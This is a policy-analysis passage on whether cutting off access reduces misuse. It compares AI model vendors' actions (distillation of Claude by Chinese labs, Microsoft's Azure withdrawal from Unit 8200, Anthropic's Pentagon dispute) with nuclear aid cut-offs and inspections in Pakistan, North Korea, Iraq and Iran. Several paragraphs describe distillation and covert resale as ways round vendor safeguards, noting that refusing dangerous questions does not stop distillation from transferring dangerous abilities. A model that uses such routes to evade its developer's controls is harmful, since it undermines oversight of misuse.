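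In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the accusation and noted that copyright does not cover a model's answers.

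The 15-day figure understates how long people had been able to use Fable, because they had access before Anthropic suspended it in June and restored it on 1 July. The total time was still short, though, and Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot copying mainly from the Opus models. The evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is stronger than the evidence that Fable made K3 possible.

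Some American companies also think the government's position is too broad. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Several of these companies sell to Chinese developers or publish open models. Evidence from China suggests distillation is widespread there. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and finds that developers are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

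It is harder to say how much distillation helps them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that it can bring very large gains in skills a developer doesn't know how to train itself, but that most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data. The evidence linking distillation to misuse comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiments, in which the company found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. If so, a vendor can't make distillation safe just by refusing dangerous questions.

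### Beijing's investigation

Distillation also sent Chinese data to the United States. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, had asked Moonshot's model to analyse footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers working for a Chinese police department had used DeepSeek to build a system that compares people's movements with police records. Anthropic could see this work only because the requests reached its servers.

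China's internet regulator reportedly questioned all seven developers, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The seven included MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of running a resale service through a shell company. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which first reported the investigation, also reported that the authorities had previously tended to tolerate the use of American models. By early October the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

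China's regulator seems to care more about the data than the copying. Alibaba ran by far the largest copying campaign, but Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that Alibaba is not the focus of the investigation. The investigation could still restrict these practices more than Anthropic's bans have, because a Chinese developer can open new accounts after an American ban but can't easily escape its own regulator.

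### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Sources in the unit, which intercepts communications, said it had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

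Microsoft ran the servers but had promised its customers not to look at what they stored there, so its new review relied on the company's own financial records, documents and messages. From these, Microsoft found that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and some AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. It could not tell what the recordings contained or what the unit did with them. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

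By then, according to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. They said it did so in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so the destination remains unconfirmed. In October the Guardian reported that Israel's main cloud contract with Amazon and Google bars the companies from restricting how the government uses their services. If the recordings did go to Amazon under that contract, Amazon had less power to stop the surveillance than Microsoft did.

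A customer that expects to lose its storage can copy everything out first, but it can't copy a model it only has access to. Large companies' storage services are also much alike, so r was close to u and the delay was probably short. Microsoft gave up little oversight, since it had never been able to see much. The withdrawal probably did not reduce the surveillance much, though losing Microsoft's AI services may have slowed some of the analysis.

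### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the customer ended the relationship. The American military was using Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied any interest in such uses but insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

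OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work the same night. OpenAI says the agreement allows all lawful uses, but keeps the models on cloud servers under its own safeguards and keeps OpenAI staff with security clearances involved. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to any lawful use. Google followed in April. Its contract reportedly contains wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

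The effect on misuse depends on whether these terms restrict the Pentagon in practice. If OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes, the military has moved to a supplier with similar limits. If the contracts only require the military to obey the law, the limits will change whenever the law does. The full contracts are not public. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude took some time even though rivals were willing to step in, but a delay of months matters little for weapons that would take years to develop.

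The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

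The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic had told the courts that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military is running it. If the ruling stands, a company may lose a contract for keeping some control over how the military uses its model. Competitors would then have a reason to give up such control in advance, which would lower t for every future replacement.

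### The case for refusing anyway

A supplier that cuts off a user at least ends its own part in the harm. Smith argued along these lines when he wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. This is a serious moral reason to withdraw access, but doing so doesn't reduce misuse if the user switches to another supplier.

Refusal can also influence other suppliers. If each company keeps providing access because it expects a rival to replace it, all of them continue, even if they could have stopped the work by refusing together, so one company has to refuse first. Canada lost business in the 1970s by demanding that customers without nuclear weapons open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but this eventually became a common rule among suppliers.

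There are some signs of this in AI. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI tightened its contract within days of signing it. But the Pentagon still found suppliers. Ten months after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it still described itself as the only frontier developer with one, and Amazon has shown no public sign of following Microsoft.

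Even if the closed vendors all refused access, the effect would be limited, because a state or developer that was cut off could still use the best open-weight models, which are only a few months behind. That gap may matter a great deal for finding new ways into a well-defended computer network, but an older open model is probably good enough for transcribing and searching intercepted phone calls.

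## Ending aid and losing leverage: Pakistan and the Khan network

American aid to Pakistan was much harder to replace than an AI model, since a customer that loses one model can usually rent another. In the 1980s the aid came to about $600 million a year, and Pakistan's air force relied on American fighters. The United States ended aid over Pakistan's hidden enrichment plant in 1979, restored and greatly enlarged it from 1981, ended it again in 1990 and restored it in 2001. During those years the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Some critics think the American penalties made such sales more likely, and others blame Washington for failing to enforce the penalties.

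### Kahuta and the first cut-off

President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India. American officials spent much of the decade trying to stop France from selling him a reprocessing plant. Meanwhile Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company URENCO, returned to Pakistan with stolen centrifuge designs and began buying parts across Europe. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and thousands of them together can produce weapons-grade uranium.

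American intelligence had assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes how Washington learned of the enrichment project only in 1978, after British customs officers noticed suspicious purchases. The plant was at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

Congress had recently passed two laws for such cases. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries that imported or exported enrichment technology without accepting IAEA inspection. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended the ban to reprocessing technology and to countries that exploded a nuclear device. In April 1979 President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment. *U.S. Sanctions on Pakistan and their Failure as Strategic Deterrent* (Pandey, 2018) puts the sum withheld at $40 million.

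At that point Kahuta was still under construction, and American intelligence expected Pakistan to test a uranium bomb in 1983 or, more likely, 1984. State Department officials already thought the chances of stopping the programme were poor with any mix of rewards and penalties. An American envoy who asked Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands to get tougher found "little enthusiasm". By September, an arms control official described himself and most of his colleagues as "scratching our heads".

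In December 1979, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. Carter's national security adviser told him that non-proliferation could no longer dictate policy towards Pakistan, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (Cronin, Kronstadt and Squassoni, 2005). Carter offered $400 million. Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, called the offer "peanuts" and waited. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to a package of $3.2 billion over several years, 80 times what Carter had withheld, and Congress let the president waive the Symington Amendment. Zia did not have to close Kahuta to get the package.

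### Certifying Pakistan every year

The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that by the summer of 1981, State Department intelligence thought Pakistan could probably build a workable device but was unlikely to make enough uranium at Kahuta for a test before 1983. Aid could therefore still give Pakistan a reason not to take the last few steps. In 1982 Reagan warned Zia that the United States would end aid if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a device.

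Two years later, Reagan added another limit in a letter to Zia, published in Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. Pakistan was to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, which is enough for reactor fuel. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the letter to threaten an aid cut explicitly, but Reagan wrote only that going above 5 per cent would have "the same implications" as the other forbidden steps. Zia's reply did not mention the limit.

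In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. The president had to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. Because the first condition was only about possessing a device, Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium and still be certified.

By 1987 Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium at its Kahuta plant. That August an American official, Michael Armacost, told President Zia that the United States had information that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans "will have to accept my word". A few weeks earlier, US agents had arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges. A US law, the Solarz Amendment, required the government to cut off aid over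 illegal purchases of this kind.

Reagan certified Pakistan anyway that December, arguing that aid was the best way to dissuade it from acquiring a bomb. In January 1988 he invoked the Solarz Amendment and waived it in the same decision. Congressman James Leach warned that the law put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was almost inevitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

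The White House defended its decision by saying that Pakistan still honoured "crucial nonproliferation criteria". Its officials had drawn lines at reprocessing, assembling a device, testing, passing on sensitive technology, and enrichment. Pakistan had not tested a device, which was the limit outsiders could most easily check. But it had broken the enrichment limit, which it could hope to hide. It may also have broken the limit on passing on technology, since by Iran's account, Iran's dealings with Khan's suppliers had begun in 1987.

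The fact that Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon while it was receiving aid is weak evidence that the aid restrained it. Pakistan also did not test for more than seven years after the aid stopped, and then tested only because India had done so first.

### The cut-off of October 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he could no longer certify Pakistan, and the Pressler Amendment took effect. Pandey reports that the amendment stopped $564 million in aid planned for the following year. It also blocked delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already partly paid for, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001).

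The two armed forces stopped holding joint exercises, and Pakistani officers no longer came to the United States for mid-career training. Many Pakistanis concluded that Washington had needed them only for the Afghan war and had "used and ditched" them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* (2013) quotes that phrase and suggests that this distrust may still have been affecting Pakistan's security cooperation two decades later.

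Rivard (1995), an American naval officer, argued in *Pakistan* that the arms ban was pushing Pakistan towards Iran and raising the risk that nuclear technology would reach Iran. He also thought the ban would make Pakistan less willing to give up its bomb, because it weakened the conventional forces Pakistan would otherwise use to hold off India. He wanted the law repealed, partly because he saw Pakistan as a useful ally against Iran and Iraq.

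The cut-off may also have restrained Pakistan's program somewhat. In February 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, told the Washington Post that the country had the parts for a bomb but had frozen production of highly enriched uranium. The government badly wanted the aid back and probably intended the freeze to help. But the freeze did not meet the Pressler Amendment's requirement that Pakistan possess no nuclear device.

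In 1995 Congress relaxed the ban enough to release $368 million of military equipment, though not the F-16s. That year, American intelligence established that a Chinese company had sold magnets to Kahuta for its centrifuges.

### Nothing left to cut in 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, flew to Islamabad to dissuade Pakistan from testing too. He later recalled offering to release the F-16s and to seek repeal of the Pressler Amendment. Pakistan's foreign minister treated this as an offer he had heard before, and Pakistan tested on 28 May.

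The Glenn Amendment now required Washington to end aid to Pakistan, but according to Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, there was no direct American aid left to end. Other lenders still had leverage. Japan suspended its loans, which had totaled $231 million the year before, and cancelled about $55 million in grants. The G7 countries agreed to oppose new non-humanitarian loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Pakistan owed about $30 billion abroad and had only $600 million in foreign currency. Morrow and Carriere conclude that the sanctions did sizeable economic damage, but President Clinton waived most of them within six months, too soon to test whether they could change policy.

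General Pervez Musharraf's coup in October 1999 triggered a separate ban on aid. President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions 11 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October Congress allowed him to waive the coup sanctions too. American aid rose from $36.8 million in the 2000 financial year to $2 billion in 2002. Pakistan kept its nuclear bombs, which it had already tested, and the missiles that could carry them to most of India.

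### How a supplier uses up its leverage

Suppose aid is worth C to the partner, and the supplier has stopped it. Let g be the partner's chance of getting the aid back if it does what the supplier asks, and w its chance of getting it back anyway. The supplier's remaining leverage is

(g − w) × C.

While aid is flowing, a fully credible threat to cut it off puts all of C at stake. Suppose aid is worth 100 in invented units. After a cut-off, if the partner puts g at 0.5 and w at 0.3, the supplier's leverage is worth only 20.

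Pakistan had good reason to put w high, because it had recovered its aid in 1981 without any nuclear concession beyond promises. Its g was low and falling. Talbott could offer to seek repeal of the Pressler Amendment, but Congress had to agree. By the end of 1999, a Pakistani government that gave up its weapons would still have faced the ban on aid after coups. Complying also meant giving up more after 1990, when Pakistan would have had to disarm next to India, than in 1979, when it would have had to abandon an unfinished plant.

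The cut-off also reduced the penalty for later offences. Pakistan had already lost the aid, so in the 1990s it could lose only its chance of getting the aid back if it tested a bomb or let Khan sell centrifuges. The Pressler Amendment had attached nearly the whole penalty to possessing a bomb, which left little further penalty for acts that were arguably more dangerous.

However, a supplier also loses leverage if it never carries out its threats. Adelman argued in 1987 that Pakistan was already breaking the enrichment limit, and that tolerating this would further damage the president's credibility. Zia had broken the limit and still received aid, so by 1990 the threat to cut off $564 million a year carried much less weight, and Bush gave up less influence by acting than the size of the aid suggests. Miller's study found that most of the benefit of sanctions comes from their effect on other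 governments. Cutting off Pakistan may have made American threats more believable to those governments, but Pakistan's own history can't show whether it did.

### Khan's customers

Most of what outsiders know about Khan's sales comes from Libya, which disclosed its suppliers when it gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, and from IAEA inquiries in Iran. Khan signed a confession in February 2004, but the Pakistani government did not publish it and had probably pressured him. Many of the dates are therefore approximate. For example, Iran told the IAEA that its centrifuge programme began in 1987, while a Pakistani general said the cooperation began in 1989.

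| Buyer | While aid flowed, to September 1990 | During the cut-off, October 1990 to September 2001 | After aid returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge dealings from 1987; scientists trained in Pakistan in 1988 | Further technology in 1991; drawings of an advanced centrifuge in 1994 | None established |
| North Korea | Possibly information on melting uranium, in the late 1980s | Help from the mid-1990s; centrifuge parts ordered from 1997 to 2000 | Possibly some help, until 2003 |
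| Libya | None known | Help from the early 1990s; 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997; two advanced centrifuges in 2000 | A bomb design in 2001 or 2002; a shipment of centrifuge equipment, seized at sea in October 2003 |

Khan sold through the network that had supplied Kahuta. A business associate ran a front company in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and agents in Europe, Africa and the Middle East bought the rest. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and Khan's group is said to have made $100 million from Libya alone. Libya also received a bomb design that reportedly contained Chinese text, which suggests that China had given the design to Pakistan. Such drawings, like the published weights of an AI model, are almost impossible to recall.

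### Whether the cut-off caused the sales

The cut-off cannot explain why the sales to Iran began, because according to Iran's dates they started three years earlier, when aid was at its height. Pakistan had been trading in enrichment technology even longer. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) recounts that Khan went to Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese officials on the technology he had stolen. Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant, and China supplied Pakistan with uranium gas. In July 1979, CIA analysts were already speculating that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq.

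The effect of ending aid on the growth of sales is harder to judge. Most of the known deliveries fall in the 11 years without aid, but by then Khan had a better product and a large network. Buyers also had their own reasons to buy. Iran, for example, returned to its nuclear programme after its war with Iraq ended in 1988. These changes would have increased sales even if aid had continued.

The case for blaming the aid cut-off is strongest for the transfers to North Korea. Pakistan had planned to deliver its bombs with F-16s, and the Pressler Amendment stopped it from getting more of the planes. It turned to North Korea for missiles, and in 1998 Khan's laboratory tested one based on a North Korean design. Many analysts think Pakistan paid at least partly in centrifuge technology, which would have been tempting for a government short of cash, though Musharraf insisted that it paid in money.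 Pakistan would probably have wanted missiles even without the cut-off. ThePrint's *US Cold War fixation let nuclear genie out of the bottle* notes that China had agreed to sell it some in 1988, when it was still receiving American aid.

Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official at the time, later said that Pakistan's army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, warned him in early 1990 that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off support. Beg has denied it. If Rowen remembered correctly, at least one powerful general saw nuclear exports as a way to respond to a cut-off. But Khan had already been dealing with Iran for some time, so Beg may have been trying to get something in return for sales he already knew about.

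The Libyan sales fit this explanation worst. Khan seems to have made them largely for money, and his network was still shipping equipment to Libya two years after aid returned. If losing aid had been the main reason for the trade, the $2 billion of aid in 2002 should have slowed it.

The effect of threatening Pakistan's aid depended largely on how far Khan acted for his government. The threat could restrain him directly only if the generals approved his sales. If he was selling privately, it could work only by making them watch him more closely. Khan reportedly told investigators that three army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew of his help to North Korea, but in public he took all the blame. Cronin and colleagues note that military officers guarded his laboratory, and that most experts think he needed help from parts of the army and the nuclear establishment. Several of his scientists had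 reportedly warned officials about him before the 1998 tests.

The United States might also have caught Khan sooner if it had stayed closer to Pakistan's army. The CIA's regular reports to Congress on weapons technology, which began in 1997, named Russia, China and North Korea as important suppliers, but never Pakistan. But American officials had also missed the early sales to Iran, when they had much more contact with Pakistani officers.

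Washington still had some influence during the cut-off. In 2000 American officials told Pakistan of their suspicions about Khan's laboratory, and in March 2001, six months before the sanctions ended, Musharraf forced Khan to retire. The pressure that finally stopped Khan came in October 2003, when Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, reportedly showed Musharraf detailed evidence of his dealings. Pakistan began detaining Khan's colleagues in November. The return of aid probably made Musharraf more willing to act, but evidence was also arriving from Iran and Libya, and the sales would have been hard to keep denying. Musharraf then pardoned Khan and refused to let American intelligence officers question him.

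### Too late, too harsh or too often waived

Adelman and his colleagues wanted to cut aid in 1987, when Pakistan was already making weapons-grade uranium but Reagan could still certify that it had no bomb. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that Pakistan may have been a covert nuclear power since as early as 1979, in which case even 1987 was too late. Cutting aid in the 1980s would also have done harm outside the nuclear field. Australian and British diplomats predicted in 1986 that Pakistan would respond by seeking an accommodation over Afghanistan, which the Reagan administration feared.

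Rivard's complaint that the 1990 cut-off was too harsh assumes that Pakistan would have felt less need for a bomb if it had had better conventional weapons. Yet in the 1980s, Pakistan received F-16s and billions of dollars, and its nuclear programme moved faster than ever. He was right that technology might reach Iran, but it had started to do so eight years before he wrote.

Pandey blames inconsistency, arguing that sanctions work mainly as a threat, and that the threat works only if the target expects no escape. Cronin and colleagues similarly describe administrations and Congress backing down each time Pakistan crossed a line. This explanation fits the 1980s well but the 1990s less well, because the ban on most aid then lasted 11 years and Pakistan still kept its weapons.

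I think the timing of the penalties did the most damage. The United States waived them while Pakistan was still building its bomb, and enforced them once Pakistan was very unlikely to give it up. The waivers also helped Khan's network survive. In December 1987 the head of State Department intelligence wrote that the network buying parts for Pakistan could not exist without "government approval, protection, and funding". The United States kept sending aid anyway, and the same network later supplied Libya.

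### Help with nuclear security after 2001

After September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani nuclear weapon or get help from an insider. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and material. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detection equipment and the training of Pakistani staff in the United States. It was a small sum compared with the $15.8 billion in security aid and military reimbursements that the Congressional Research Service counts between 2002 and 2012.

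Both governments limited the programme. Washington decided not to share its warhead-locking technology, partly for legal reasons, because Pakistan has never joined the NPT. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. They also refused to let Americans visit the sites, so Washington could not confirm where most of the equipment had gone.

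No theft of a Pakistani weapon has been publicly confirmed, and no later sales on the scale of Khan's have come to light. It is impossible to say how much of this is due to American help. After the 1998 tests, Pakistan had set up the Strategic Plans Division to manage its arsenal, and the army had strong reasons of its own to keep its weapons from militants who were attacking it.

The help worked best where the two governments wanted the same thing. In 2005 an American official said Pakistan might help stop nuclear parts from reaching a country such as Iran, but would never help stop its own purchases. In 2003 a dealer in South Africa tried to send a Pakistani firm 66 high-speed switches that can set off a nuclear weapon, and the State Department reportedly blocked a request to send American investigators to Pakistan. Leaked American cables show that as late as 2009, with aid near its peak,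 Pakistan refused to hand back highly enriched uranium from an ageing research reactor.

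## Losing inspection: North Korea, Iran, Iraq and outside testing of AI

International inspectors never got into Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, so the United States lost no inspection access there when it ended aid. In North Korea, Iraq and Iran, inspectors had worked for years and then lost most of their access. Without inspections, outsiders may miss dangerous work or suspect work that doesn't exist. The second mistake can be as damaging as the first, since a government may go to war over it.

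### Missed work and false suspicion

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a partner is hiding a weapons programme. Inspectors would detect a real programme 80 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if there were none. If they report a programme, the chance that one exists rises to 89 per cent. If they report nothing, it falls to 18 per cent.

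Suppose the government will bomb the suspected sites if it puts the chance above some threshold. The table shows how often it makes each mistake, as a share of all such cases.

| Situation | Misses a real programme | Bombs a partner that has none |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors present, threshold of 40 or 60 per cent | 10% | 5% |
| No inspectors, threshold of 40 per cent | 0% | 50% |
| No inspectors, threshold of 60 per cent | 50% | 0% |

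Without inspectors, the estimate stays at 50 per cent whatever the partner is doing, so the decision depends only on how cautious the government is.

Inspections help only if the government trusts inspectors to find a real programme. If it thinks they would find one just 20 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers its estimate of the chance that a programme exists only to 47 per cent, so a government with the lower threshold will still bomb.

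Losing the inspectors can also tempt a partner to hide more. Allison and Herzog describe states that build up civilian nuclear technology within the rules and postpone any decision to make a bomb. Such a state may switch to secret work if it thinks detection has weakened. Allison and Herzog model this as the gap between the state's ability to hide and outsiders' ability to detect, which they set at 20 and 50 on an invented scale. They worry mainly that AI will improve states' ability to hide over the coming decade, but sending inspectors home weakens detection immediately.

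### North Korea's frozen plutonium

In the spring of 1994 North Korea took about 8,000 spent fuel rods out of its reactor at Yongbyon. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, under which it left the rods in a storage pond under IAEA seal, kept the reactor switched off and stopped building two much larger ones. The CIA later estimated that the larger reactors could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 55 bombs at 5 kilograms each. North Korea never finished either reactor, even after the agreement collapsed.

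Neither side kept up its commitment. Cortright and Lopez report in *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks* that the United States fell behind on oil deliveries and work on the promised reactors lagged, while a newly Republican Congress turned against the approach. They quote the scholar Leon Sigal, who found North Korea at first "punctilious in observing the letter of the agreement".

The agreement also gave Washington a way to check its suspicions. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated a visit and promised more food aid around the same time. In May 1999 its team found largely empty tunnels that did not suit a reactor or a reprocessing plant. A return visit a year later found much the same. If Washington had stopped the oil shipments in 1998 instead, it might still believe today that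 North Korea had been building a nuclear plant there.

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials about uranium enrichment. The next month the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Oil shipments to North Korea stopped, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in February it restarted its reactor. By the summer it had told American officials that it had reprocessed all its spent fuel rods.

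American intelligence could not confirm this. The best early evidence came from Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, whom North Korea invited to Yongbyon in January 2004 as part of a private delegation. He saw that the pond no longer held the rods, and his hosts gave him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal. He thought it probably was plutonium, but could not tell whether it came from those rods. The rods had contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs.

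On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. American officials estimated its yield at less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Nagasaki bomb's.

### Whether stopping the oil was a mistake

Hecker argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that the Bush administration gave up working limits on plutonium, which North Korea could turn into bombs within months, because of an enrichment programme that was still years from producing anything. He thinks the administration should have confronted North Korea about the uranium while keeping the plutonium frozen.

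Officials who wanted to stop the oil replied that North Korea was already breaking the Agreed Framework, which committed it to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment. They argued that the inspectors were monitoring an old reactor while the real programme moved elsewhere, and that the oil rewarded the deception. Some had wanted to end the agreement anyway. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote that the enrichment evidence gave him the hammer he needed to shatter it.

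The officials were right that North Korea wanted enrichment. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges, installed so quickly that he thought it must have practised at another site. But the officials were less certain about the size of the programme than they had sounded in 2002. By early 2007, American intelligence had high confidence that North Korea had bought enrichment equipment, but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed.

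Even on the CIA's 2002 forecast, I can't see what the cut-off gained. If the oil had continued and North Korea had kept cheating, it might have had enough uranium for about four bombs by the end of 2006. Stopping the oil left the enrichment plant open and added the five or six bombs' worth of plutonium in the rods, plus about one more for each year the reactor ran. I think Hecker has the better argument, because the United States could have made the next oil shipment conditional on a visit, as it had bargained for access to Kumchang-ri.

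One reasonable objection is that North Korea, which had let the Americans see empty tunnels, might never have let them see real centrifuges. The United States would have been sending oil to a partner it knew was cheating, which would have weakened its threats to others. But it could still have stopped the oil later, and the rods would have stayed under seal in the meantime.

About two years after the inspectors left, Cortright and Lopez proposed offering North Korea oil and a provisional security guarantee in return for renewed monitoring. The United States and four other countries made a similar deal with it in 2007, and inspectors returned that July as the first 50,000 tons of oil arrived. By then North Korea had reprocessed the rods and tested a nuclear device.

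### Iraq after the inspectors left

In most of the cases so far, supply and inspection ended at about the same time, so the effects of each loss are hard to separate. Iraq, however, lost its inspectors eight years after the United Nations imposed sanctions. UN weapons inspectors withdrew on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began bombing. Iraq had already stopped cooperating with them, and it refused to let them back for almost four years, while the sanctions continued.

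The sanctions restricted Iraq's weapons programmes. Cortright and Lopez cite estimates that the sanctions cost the government as much as $250 billion in oil revenue. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under a UN scheme, but buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Saddam Hussein's government got around $10.1 billion through smuggling and kickbacks, which was too little to pay for a large weapons programme. Navies and police forces also intercepted weapons-related goods bound for Iraq. The sanctions also had the important indirect effect of pushing Iraq to accept inspection.

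After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, but that Saddam wanted to rebuild these weapons once the sanctions were gone. The sanctions had therefore held back a government that still wanted the weapons, but they also caused terrible suffering among ordinary Iraqis.

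Outsiders knew little of this at the time. A US Senate committee found in 2004 that after the inspectors left, American intelligence agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. Analysts relied instead on what they knew of Iraq's past. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

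Iraq had made the problem worse in 1991 by secretly destroying many of its weapons without keeping proper records. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that a document suggested Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. Those bombs might have been in a bunker, or the old paperwork might have been wrong. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed left a similar doubt about chips.

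When a navy enforcing the sanctions caught a forbidden shipment, officials in Washington tended to assume that much more had got through, according to Cortright and Lopez. They took evidence that Iraq wanted banned goods as evidence that it had them.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 16 March, Vice President Dick Cheney said that the IAEA's director was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Saddam was doing. The agency had indeed missed Iraqi nuclear work before 1991. In the terms of the earlier example, Cheney thought inspectors were so unlikely to find a hidden programme that a clean report hardly mattered. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

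The loss of inspections was only one cause of the war, since some members of the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam regardless. But four more years of inspections would have produced a long record of clean reports, making it much harder for the administration to persuade Congress that Iraq was close to a bomb. The four months of inspections just before the war were too short to make up for the gap.

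### Iran after the American withdrawal

Iran is a different kind of test because inspectors were reporting that it was complying with its nuclear agreement when the United States withdrew. Under the agreement, reached in July 2015, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted unusually close inspection, and in return other governments lifted many of their sanctions. President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A week earlier, Israel had revealed stolen Iranian files about past weapons work. The files added detail, but the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran's organised weapons work had largely ended in 2003.

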